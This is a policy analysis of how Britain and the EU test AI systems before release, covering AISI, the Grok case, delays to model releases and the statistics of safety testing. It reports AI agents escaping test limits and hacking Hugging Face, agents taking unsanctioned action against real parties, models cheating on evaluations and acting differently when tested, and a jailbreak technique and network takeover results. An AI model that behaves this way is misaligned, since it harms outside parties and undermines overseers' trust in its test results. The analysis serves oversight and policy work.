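The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is stricter. A self-driving car needs authorisation from the transport secretary, who must be satisfied that it can drive itself safely and legally. A company must take responsibility for how the car drives, and commits a crime if it withholds certain safety information. Parliament also set a standard for acceptable risk, which the EU's AI Act leaves to providers of systems like Finch. Ministers must write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act doesn't give a number for this, so somebody still has to decide how to measure a careful driver. In 2025 the government said it expected the full system to be running in the second half of 2027.

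Data protection law covers many more products but requires less. An organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. A gym chain that wants to admit members by facial recognition, for example, must describe the system, explain why it needs facial data rather than membership cards, assess the risks to members and say how it will reduce them. If a high risk would remain, the chain must consult the data protection regulator before starting. The regulator normally has up to eight weeks to give written advice, and can forbid the use.

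In most cases, though, the gym keeps the assessment in its own files. The organisation that decides how to use the data must carry out the assessment, and that is often the customer rather than the software company. The duty concerns only personal data, so a model that explained how to culture a pathogen would raise no data protection issue by doing so.

None of these laws would make Alder look for the dangers that most worry people about frontier models. That work falls to AISI.

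### How AISI tests a model

AISI began in 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million and became an institute that November. It tests models before and after release "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers", as the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in October 2025.

No compute threshold or other legal trigger requires developers to submit a model to AISI, so they arrange tests with AISI by agreement. If Alder plans a release in March, it and AISI have to agree when AISI gets the model, which version it gets and how both will handle confidential information. In 2025 the government signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, which made such arrangements more regular. But the memorandums are statements of intent that AISI couldn't enforce in court.

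AISI can test the safeguards on the version of the model that Alder's customers will get, but to measure the model's abilities it needs a version that refuses less, as do evaluators under the EU's code. It may also want to read the model's reasoning, which might show whether the model is deliberately underperforming.

AISI concentrates on severe harms. Its testers examine whether a model could help with a biological or chemical attack, how well it can break into computer networks, what it can do without supervision, and how well its safeguards resist attack. Some tests are sets of questions with known answers. In others, the model gets tools and a task, such as taking over a simulated network, and the testers record how far it gets. Experts also question the model at length or try to talk it out of refusing.

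In one early example, the test results were published only after customers had begun using the model. AISI and its US counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in autumn 2024. The tests covered biology, cyber skills, software and AI development, and safeguards. Anthropic released the model in October, and the two institutes published their account about four weeks later, with a warning that their time and resources had been limited.

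British law sets no minimum length for a test. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, whereas AISI gets whatever time it can agree with the developer. If Alder finishes its model late and doesn't delay the launch, AISI will probably have fewer days to test it.

The developer can use AISI's findings to fix a weak safeguard before launch. AISI can also tell ministers what the newest models can do. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, who read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day. In the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), AISI warns that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it calls this highly uncertain.

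AISI makes only some of its test results public. It publishes some results about named models, including from its cyber tests, and has also combined results from many models to describe trends without identifying each one. There are good reasons to keep some details private, since a full account of how testers got a model to help with a nerve agent would help someone trying to make one. But this secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether a developer acted on what AISI told it.

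### How much testing AISI does

AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, a little over one a month since it started. That total includes models it tested only after release, so it doesn't show how many developers let AISI look for problems before release. It also counts models AISI examined briefly the same as those it studied for weeks.

*Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament, put AISI's technical staff at more than 100. The evaluation unit of the EU's AI Office had 36 people shortly before the Office's enforcement powers took effect. The two figures may cover different kinds of work, but Britain seems to have more testers than the EU and less legal power to use them.

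AISI's current budget is harder to establish. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the latest Budget provided £500 million on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. The £500 million also has to pay for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement gives no separate figure for testing, so neither sum should be treated as AISI's budget.

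### What AISI cannot compel

If Alder refused to hand over its model in February, AISI could not order it to. AISI also could not demand the weights, make Alder report a laboratory accident, require a better safeguard or delay the launch. Once Alder released the model, AISI could pay for access like any other customer, but by then the public might already have been exposed to the danger AISI was looking for.

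Timing matters even more for models with downloadable weights. AISI can download such a model without anyone's permission and study it as closely as it likes. But if it finds something alarming, the developer can't recall the copies other people have made.

In May 2024 the House of Commons science committee found that AISI had been unable to get early access to some developers' models. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access despite what companies had agreed at a summit the previous November.

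### From a manifesto promise to a cyber bill

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, in which the government lists its planned laws, repeated the aim in vaguer terms but did not name a bill. Ministers discussed a bill for the next two years but never published one, and the King's Speech of May 2026 did not include one either.

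The issue became more urgent that July, when OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about the incident, asking what reporting rules cover such cases and whether voluntary commitments are still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

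The government had not decided how to regulate AI. On 18 September The Guardian reported on a lapsed plan for compulsory testing. Five days later, in a letter to a different committee, Narayan (2026) denied having written to Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before, and said the full range of interventions was still under consideration. In early October *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs, notes continuing disagreement more widely about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

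On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own technology. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published the same day, includes the minister's message to those companies: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." This was only a request, because no minister had the power to stop a company from releasing a system.

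The government used the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already going through Parliament, instead of a separate AI bill. It updates the security rules for essential services. According to Westminster Brief, the existing rules cover energy, health, transport, drinking water, digital infrastructure and some digital services. The bill adds data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

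The government tabled its AI amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment should help the government find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers will consult the industry and then set out the detail in secondary legislation, which is regulations they make under powers given by an Act.

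The House of Commons considered the House of Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office was still promising to pass the bill and to add a further amendment about whether the rules should cover government services.

### Which developers the amendment reaches

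The amendment does not single out developers by training compute, revenue or what their models can do. Smith (2026), a critic, gives the broadest account of its reach in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Smith argues that a developer anywhere in the world could count as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre used its model. The government could then inspect the developer, test its model or make it run tests, and penalise it if it refused. On Smith's reading, this could apply even if an energy company had only downloaded the model.

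Alder might be a critical supplier if a water company used its model to help control pumps. If Alder sold the same model only to games studios, the rules probably wouldn't cover it, although the model would be just as capable of breaking into a network. Because the test is based on who depends on the model, it could miss a very dangerous model that has few customers or that its developer still uses only internally.

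The Cabinet Office describes a narrower purpose for the changes, which is to protect hospitals and utilities from AI-related risks, including AI agents that escape human control, and to learn from serious incidents and near misses. Both accounts could be accurate, because a government can take a wide power and intend to use it sparingly. But later ministers could use the same power differently, which strengthens Smith's complaint that Parliament had little time to examine the clause.

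Even on the broad reading, the amendment falls short of a general duty to test models before release. It would most naturally apply to developers that already supply an essential service, so it might cover their next model but not a new developer's first. It also does little about biological weapons, because someone could use a chatbot to make a pathogen without accessing the computers of an essential service such as a power station. No developer has new duties under it yet, because the bill still has to become law and ministers still have to write the regulations.

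### Ten gaps

A wider list of what is missing came from MPs on 18 November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise, but notes that it is not a regulator and that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI. It identifies ten gaps, which would affect a developer such as Alder roughly as follows:

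1. **Acceptable harm:** no official definition tells Alder how much risk is too much.
2. **Access to models:** no public body has a general power to demand Alder's model for testing.
3. **Independent verification:** nobody has to check Alder's claims about safety.
4. **Work before release:** controls on training, containment and internal use are insufficient.
5. **Safety evidence:** Alder can release a model without first producing evidence that it is safe.
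6. **Incident reporting:** Alder has no general duty to report an accident involving its model.
7. **Power to stop:** the government cannot restrict or halt a release.
8. **Irreversible release:** safeguards are too weak for models that a developer can't take back, such as those with downloadable weights.
9. **Liability and redress:** people harmed by AI lack adequate ways to get compensation.
10. **Whistleblowers:** employees who reveal dangers have too little protection.

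Several of these gaps make others worse. If AISI had a right to test Alder's model but nobody could delay the launch, a bad result might lead only to an argument and perhaps a critical report. A power to stop releases would be hard to use without access, because ministers would have to rely on Alder's own account of the danger. They would also need some idea of acceptable risk first, or every decision would look arbitrary. The lack of a definition of acceptable risk is probably the hardest gap to fill. The EU has given the AI Office powers over access and withdrawal, but still lets providers choose their own risk thresholds.

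Parliament could strengthen whistleblower protections for employees without deciding anything about testing. These employees may be the only people who know about a problem in a model that their company hasn't released or shown to AISI.

The committee suggests five approaches that would work together: targeted laws against known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm would resemble British employers' existing broad duty to protect their workers as far as is reasonably practicable. Employers must work out for themselves what that involves. A similar duty on Alder would cover new dangers without a new statute, but would give Alder less guidance on which tests to run than the EU's code does.

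The report is not binding. By convention the government replies to a committee within about two months, so a reply is due in January 2027. The government has already taken up some of the same ideas. On 30 November Burnham proposed four principles for international agreement, including prompt incident reporting and independent experts to check how developers manage risk, and suggested that the experts might work inside the companies. The Prime Minister's Office said that Burnham had asked the companies to be transparent and was offering them AISI's help with evaluation.

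### Cooperation or compulsion

The case for voluntary testing is that developers may show more to scientists who can't punish them. A company's engineers might tell AISI about a strange result they don't yet understand, or share a version of a model without safeguards. If AISI could fine the company, the company's lawyers would probably want to read every message first. AISI can also change its tests as quickly as models change.

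Britain also has limited bargaining power. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and the Business and Trade Committee describes them as outside the UK's jurisdictional reach. Ministers have to consider that a developer that disliked a British testing law could release its model elsewhere first. In July 2026, the committee's chair said in *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) that the United States had recently delayed British access to some advanced models.

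Critics answer that voluntary testing agreements fail when they matter most, because the developers with the most reason to refuse a test are those worried about the results or late for a launch. AISI could therefore work well with all its partner companies and still miss the most dangerous release. Even when AISI does get access, the developer can release the model regardless of the findings.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that researches the effects of data and AI on society, has made this argument since AISI's first year. It wants AISI's testing to become part of a legal system in which public bodies can compel access to models and block the release of unsafe ones. It has pointed to how the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines and medical devices. Under a similar system, Alder would have to wait for official approval. The regulator would have to say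 what counts as enough evidence of safety, which people who test frontier models still disagree about.

Trust and legal powers can coexist. The medicines regulator, for example, gives companies scientific advice while they develop a drug and later decides whether they may sell it. Companies still ask for the advice, partly because they will need the approval. Parliament could likewise give AISI, or a regulator working with it, a right to test the most capable models for a minimum period before release, and leave any further access to voluntary agreement. This right would matter mainly when a developer refused testing. Parliament would still have to decide who could delay a release after a bad result, and on what evidence.

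The argument from trust therefore supports separating AISI's scientists from the officials who impose fines more than it supports leaving access entirely to the developers. The risk that companies will launch elsewhere is a more serious objection. The size of that risk depends on how much a short delay would cost them and how much they want British customers.

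## The same products under UK and EU rules

Suppose Rowan sells Finch, its recruitment tool, in both Paris and London. Another company does the same with software that looks for tumours in medical scans, and Alder releases a new frontier model in both places on the same day. British and EU law treat the scan software much alike, but they treat Finch and Alder's model very differently:

| Product | Assessment before release or first use | Who carries it out | Main law | Who can stop it |
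|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool, EU | Risks to health, safety and rights, from December 2027 | The provider, plus any public body that uses the tool | AI Act | National market surveillance authorities, or the AI Office if the provider also made the model |
| Hiring tool, UK | Risks to applicants from the use of their personal data | The employer | Data protection law | The data protection regulator |
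| Scan software, EU | Safety and performance, plus the AI Act's requirements from August 2028 | The manufacturer and a notified body | Medical Device Regulation and AI Act | The notified body before sale, national authorities afterwards |
| Scan software, UK | Safety and performance | The manufacturer and, above the lowest risk class, an approved body | Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | The approved body before sale, the medicines regulator afterwards |
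| Frontier model, EU | Systemic risks | The provider, usually with outside evaluators | AI Act | The European Commission |
| Frontier model, UK | None required | AISI, if the developer agrees | None | Only the developer |

Most of the difference between the UK and EU rules for Finch will begin in December 2027. Until then, the main assessment in both places is the one that data protection law requires of the employer. After that, Rowan will have to meet the AI Act's requirements before selling Finch in Paris, but not in London. A British applicant who suspects discrimination can sue the employer under the Equality Act 2010, but only after being rejected, and suing is harder without the logs that the AI Act requires.

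The rules for scan software are similar because Britain's 2002 regulations put EU directives into British law. The EU has since replaced those directives with a stricter regulation, but both systems still require outside checks for riskier devices. Great Britain also accepts devices with the EU's CE marking, so a manufacturer can often sell in both places after one assessment. However, the EU requires an outside check for some diagnostic software that Britain has put in its lowest risk class. From August 2028, the AI Act will add requirements on data, logs and human oversight. A British hospital that buys new CE-marked software should then get a product that meets those requirements, even though British law doesn't impose them.

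Something similar could happen with Finch and Alder's model, since few companies want to maintain a separate British version. British customers would then benefit from tests that EU law requires the company to run. But British officials would have no general right to see the results or act on them.

### Grok on X

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on the social network X used its AI chatbot, Grok, to undress real people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that this took only a picture and a few words. Vergnolle also cites a campaign group's figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

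Both Britain and the EU already required large platforms to assess some risks before making changes, under laws on online platforms rather than AI. In Britain, section 9 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires a platform to assess the risk of illegal content before any significant change to its design or operation. This duty took effect in March 2025, and a matching duty on risks to children followed in July. In the EU, Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large platforms to assess systemic risks every year and before deploying functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

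The British duty applies to smaller changes than the EU duty, because a change only has to be significant, not critical. The EU duty covers more kinds of harm, including gender-based violence and damage to mental well-being. Under both laws the platform assesses itself and needs no approval to go ahead.

Britain therefore requires a pre-deployment assessment for some AI, depending on where the AI appears. On 3 February the communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), explained that the Online Safety Act doesn't cover a chatbot if it only talks to one user at a time, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and can't produce pornography. The Act covered Grok's images on X because users could share them there, but Ofcom could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. Since 6 February it has been a crime in Britain to create such intimate images or ask for them,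 but that law is aimed at the user. The EU's new ban on "nudification" applies to the company that provides the generator, whether or not the generator is part of a social network.

### What the regulators investigated

Ofcom (2026) contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. It was investigating whether X had assessed the risks before changing its service, prevented and removed illegal images, and kept children away from pornography. On 15 January Ofcom noted that X said it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people.

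The EU investigation began on 26 January, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). It covers whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks from Grok, and whether X sent the Commission a risk report before deploying Grok's functions. The Commission also extended an older investigation into how X recommends posts.

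Neither regulator has announced a decision on Grok. Ofcom sent X legally binding demands for information and, according to Digital Policy Alert, planned an audit of X and Grok using its own accounts. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that it narrowed the case in October to X's duties on illegal content. It had found that accounts not verified as belonging to adults could sometimes see pornography that X's age checks should have blocked. X fixed this, and Ofcom said the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom has yet to issue a provisional notice, which must come before any final decision against X. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, but for other breaches, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026).

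Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X had offered image generation through Grok since 2024, so it could have covered Grok in the later reports. Vergnolle argues that it had to, because Grok is either part of X or a related system. The Commission has yet to decide this. If Vergnolle is right, the case shows a general weakness of self-assessment, because the company also chooses what to assess. Rowan could likewise leave a new feature out of Finch's risk assessment, and outsiders might not notice until it caused harm.

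The case also shows how slowly such duties can work. X changed Grok within days of Ofcom's first contact, but regulators elsewhere and the press were also pursuing the matter, so it is hard to say what persuaded the company. The legal cases have taken far longer. On 3 December the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not adequately assessed the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). This confirms that the Commission will treat a poor risk assessment as a breach in itself. But it opened that case in April 2024, and at the same pace it would reach preliminary findings on Grok in about August 2028.

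Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to order advertisers to withdraw from a site or internet providers to block it. However, Ofcom can seek such an order only while a breach continues, according to *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom to a House of Lords committee. If X's changes in January worked, Ofcom has probably lost that option for Grok's images. Griffiths suggests that Parliament consider letting Ofcom order temporary measures in urgent cases. The Commission already has such a power under the Digital Services Act.

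### The argument about access to models

Ministers have a different reason for not copying the EU's rules on frontier models. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a country that legislated might find it had "lost access to the frontier models". He opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). Officials also worry that AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

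Reynolds spoke the day after Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, called for independent researchers to get access to advanced models before release. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), Metreweli compared this with safety checks on aircraft and medicines. Metreweli also put AISI's funding at £80 million a year, against more than £2 trillion spent worldwide on AI. The government prefers an international agreement, which it hopes to pursue when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

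The best evidence on whether rules delay or prevent model releases comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by the research organisation GovAI. The paper covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares release dates in the EU and the UK with those in the United States, and uses public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU (about 41) and 7% in the UK (about 26).

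GovAI found 68 cases of delay or non-release and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Another nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. Public sources probably include many of the companies' own explanations, and a company that dislikes a law has some reason to blame it for a late product. Still, 56 of 68 is a large share, and Reynolds is right that regulation can delay models.

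Data protection law was mainly responsible for the delays, especially its limits on training models with personal data. Markeviciute notes in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that technology companies also commonly blame the AI Act and the EU's competition rules on large platforms, but GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act or any other law outside data protection had caused delays.

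Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, yet the EU had more delays. GovAI thinks this is probably because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If so, companies respond to uncertainty and enforcement as well as to the legal duty. A British testing law with a clear scope and a fixed timetable might cause less delay than a vague one, even if it required more work.

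The headline percentages also give equal weight to minor and major models. The UK never had to wait for the top-ranked model on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The EU waited once, for 71 days, when Anthropic held back the web version of Claude 3 Opus, but European software developers could build on the model as soon as American ones could. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK, the highest rates of the four companies, so the combined rate for the other three was below the headline figures. Delays became less common over time. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either place.

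It is still unclear whether the AI Act will keep models out of the EU. Its duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, after the data end. Companies may have released their models on time because the duties were easy to meet, or because nobody could yet fine them. Releases since August are better evidence, particularly if the Commission starts to penalise providers.

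Even a reassuring result would be harder to apply to Britain. Britain has about 70 million people to the EU's 450 million or so, so a developer would give up a much smaller market by leaving. If British law differed from the EU's, developers would also have to do extra work to serve that smaller market. Officials fear that developers would stop giving models to AISI before release, which the study can't detect because it counts public releases.

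Declining to legislate would not guarantee the UK access to AI models. Several developers have recently offered models only to selected organisations, and GovAI reports that Anthropic withdrew its Fable and Mythos models because of American export controls. GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now limit European access more than regulation does.

Britain could make a testing law easier to comply with by accepting work that companies have already done for the EU, as it does with medical devices. For example, Parliament could require Alder to give AISI the same model report that it sends to the AI Office. This would add little work, so Alder would have little reason to keep its model out of Britain. AISI would have more information but would still need Alder's agreement to test the model before release.

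## What pre-deployment tests can and cannot show

The model report that Alder might send to both the AI Office and AISI consists mostly of test results. Its value depends on how much a few days or weeks of testing can show about a product that people may use for years.

### Kinds of test

A capability test measures what a model can do, either on short tasks or in a whole simulated network. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed all the short network attack tasks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 94%. Once a model scores 94%, a test can show little improvement in the next one.

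A safeguard test measures whether a model's protections stop people from misusing those abilities. Testers try to get round the protections, or "jailbreak" the model. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for Sol. This is good evidence of improvement, but OpenAI chose the attacks, so real attackers might succeed more or less often than 8.5% of the time.

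An uplift trial measures how much a model helps beginners. Suppose testers give 20 volunteers a chatbot and another 20 only a search engine, then ask both groups to complete a harmless laboratory task that resembles a step in making a pathogen. Six people succeed with the chatbot and two without it. With groups this small, even a difference that large could easily be due to chance. A larger trial would take longer, and the developer might replace the model before the trial ended. Uplift trials are still the most direct way to find out whether a model's knowledge is useful to people without expertise.

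For high-risk systems such as Finch, Rowan's recruitment tool, the main tests measure accuracy and bias. When Rowan tested Finch on CVs from 1,000 men and 1,000 women, it shortlisted women at 85% of the men's rate. If Rowan picked the CVs at random, the 95% confidence interval for that figure is about 71% to 102%. So Rowan can't tell whether Finch really meets an 80% threshold. With ten times as many CVs and the same rates, the interval would narrow to between 80% and 90%.

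Results from different companies are also hard to compare. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) finds that testing tools produce incompatible outputs, and that measures and thresholds vary between sectors and levels of risk. If Rowan reports shortlisting rates and a competitor reports error rates, an authority can't easily tell whose product is fairer.

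### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose Alder's testers ask Wren, its chatbot, for help with a nerve agent 300 times, and Wren refuses every time. If Wren's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 300 trials the bound is 1%, so Alder can be reasonably confident that Wren refuses at least 99% of such requests. But if people made a million such requests, a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 dangerous answers. To show that the rate is below one in a million, Alder would need about three million trials without a failure.

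Even the 1% figure holds only if the trials are independent. If the testers wrote 30 requests and reworded each one ten times, Wren's answers to the ten versions of a request would probably be similar. In the worst case, Alder would have only 30 independent trials, and the bound would be about 10%.

The trials must also represent real use, which is harder to achieve. Attackers look for requests that work rather than choosing them at random, and they can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 300 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers can also share successful methods. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique for finding jailbreaks that work on many requests, even against the best-defended systems. Levy and Perl cite research in which minor changes to the form of a request made leading models switch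 between refusing and complying 5–20% of the time.

Under one proposed certification framework, the authority that sets the acceptable failure rate would also have to define the range of inputs the test must cover. Anyone could then repeat the test against the same criteria, and the company would have to do so after any material update. For an automatic braking system in cars, for example, the overall failure rate combines the rates in glare, with a scratched lens and with sensor noise, weighting each by how often the condition occurs on the road. The weighting corrects for a test with too few pictures of glare, provided that someone knows how common glare is.

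The framework doesn't cover deliberate attacks, so it suits Finch or a braking system better than Wren's defences against someone who wants a nerve agent. It would also need an enormous number of trials to meet very strict thresholds. In the braking example the acceptable failure rate is one in a billion. If this applied to each image, Hoeffding's inequality, the formula that the framework uses, would require this many images for 99% confidence, even if the system made no mistakes:

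ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

The test would take about 73,000 years at a million images a second. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formula is very conservative. The simpler calculation for trials without failures would require 4.6 billion images, but it also assumes that the test images represent real roads.

### AISI's hardest simulated network

A test that finds a dangerous ability needs far fewer trials. On 1 December 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, about its hardest simulated company network so far. AISI had left a weak route in earlier networks for the models to find, but it left none in Zero Energy.

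The network belonged to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design, Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. Its protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated computer for administrators. Each model started on a machine connected to the network, but without login details for the network. It had to take control of the research department's Windows computers by recovering a scrambled form of an administrator's password. AISI gave the models no help beyond stating this goal.

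| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, which implies with 95% confidence that its true success rate under the same conditions is above about 78%. Both models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulations.

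The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI tested them without their cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer can do. The network had automated defences but no staff responding to the attack. AISI had turned off some Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked the latest security updates. An error in the router settings also let the models disguise their connections as internal ones, so they could skip breaking into the outer machines. The result is so stronger evidence that the models can take over a network once inside than that they can get in from outside. AISI plans to test these two starting points separately.

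Other conditions may have made the models look weaker than they are. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". Larger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance could improve performance. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the test can't replace an uplift trial.

### Carrying a result over to the next model

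OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, and within months its limits proved a poor guide to those of its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Irregular found that the success rate in finding and exploiting software flaws rose from 85% for Sol to 100% for Astra. Astra therefore probably wouldn't have qualified for the EU code's exception from outside testing for "similarly safe or safer" models. But on the network attack tasks alone, the difference would have looked small because Sol already scored 94%. The exception is safe only if the benchmarks are hard enough for the older model to fail a good part of them.

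Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI's later result is consistent with this because AISI used different targets, but a regulator who had read only Irregular's evaluation would have underestimated the model.

Even two versions of the same model can differ. After testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before deployment, AISI received a newer version, which became the first model to complete both simulated networks AISI was using at the time. A better model doesn't improve at everything, either. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests. If Rowan replaces the model inside Finch with a more capable one, it can't assume that Finch will still treat men and women as equally as before.

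### Time, access and effort

Evaluators told Axios that they sometimes got only days with a model before release, where they used to get weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). They often share one connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says such problems arise because companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them.

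Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, writes that AISI tested the pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. The model usually finished in 15.4 hours, so four days were enough. A typical GPT-6 Astra run would have taken almost half of the four days, so a slower model with the same abilities might have run out of time and appeared to fail. The 20 working days that the EU's code suggests might have been enough for such a model.

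Testers can also miss an ability by giving the model too little computing power. They usually limit how many tokens it can use for reasoning and actions combined. When AISI raised this limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens in its cyber tests, the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about two hours to about 14, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens, so a limit of 50 million would have stopped at least half of its successful runs. Sol failed, but AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

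A model can fail a test for reasons other than inability. When AISI reviewed 6,390 records of earlier tests, it found cases in which models had refused the task or their tools had malfunctioned. The score alone would not distinguish these cases from inability. Scores can also overstate ability. AISI found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, and a model that cheats can score well without the skill being tested. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so good behaviour in an evaluation may not continue in real use.

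More money would solve some of these problems, but good tests are expensive. The head of one evaluation company told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would require buying information about unpublished software flaws, which costs $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw.

### Before and after release

A test just before release cannot prevent harm that happens earlier, while a company is working on a model, as when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. AISI has disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims would already cause harm during training or internal tests, so release is no longer the important barrier.

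OpenAI has moved one check earlier. It says GPT-6 Astra had to go through an alignment evaluation, which examines whether a model behaves as its developer intends, before staff could use it. But further training can change a model after an early test, so developers need to test at several points. A law that requires only one assessment therefore has to specify which point matters most.

Test results can become misleading after release if Alder connects its model to new tools, the bank fine-tunes it, or somebody publishes a new jailbreak. OpenAI reruns earlier jailbreaks to check that Astra still resists them, but this helps only against attacks OpenAI already knows about. Falling prices can also make a result misleading, because an attack that was too expensive for most criminals at the time of the test may later cost very little.

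If Alder lets anyone download the model's weights, it can't recall them, and users can remove the safeguards. Testers can then learn little from a safeguard test about how people will use the model. AISI examined whether leaving dangerous material out of the training data could solve this for models that work with proteins. It found this effective but not necessarily durable once somebody fine-tunes the model. For models with downloadable weights, testers should therefore measure capability without safeguards and after fine-tuning, and they have to do it before release.

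Open models are also catching up with closed ones. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. According to The Decoder, AISI sees this gap as time for defenders to prepare before the same abilities become available without comparable safeguards. AISI cautions that the finding doesn't show whether open models will repeat the larger jumps that closed models have made since. If they do, a British or European test of a closed model would give a few months' warning before anyone could download a model with similar abilities.

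### The case for imperfect tests

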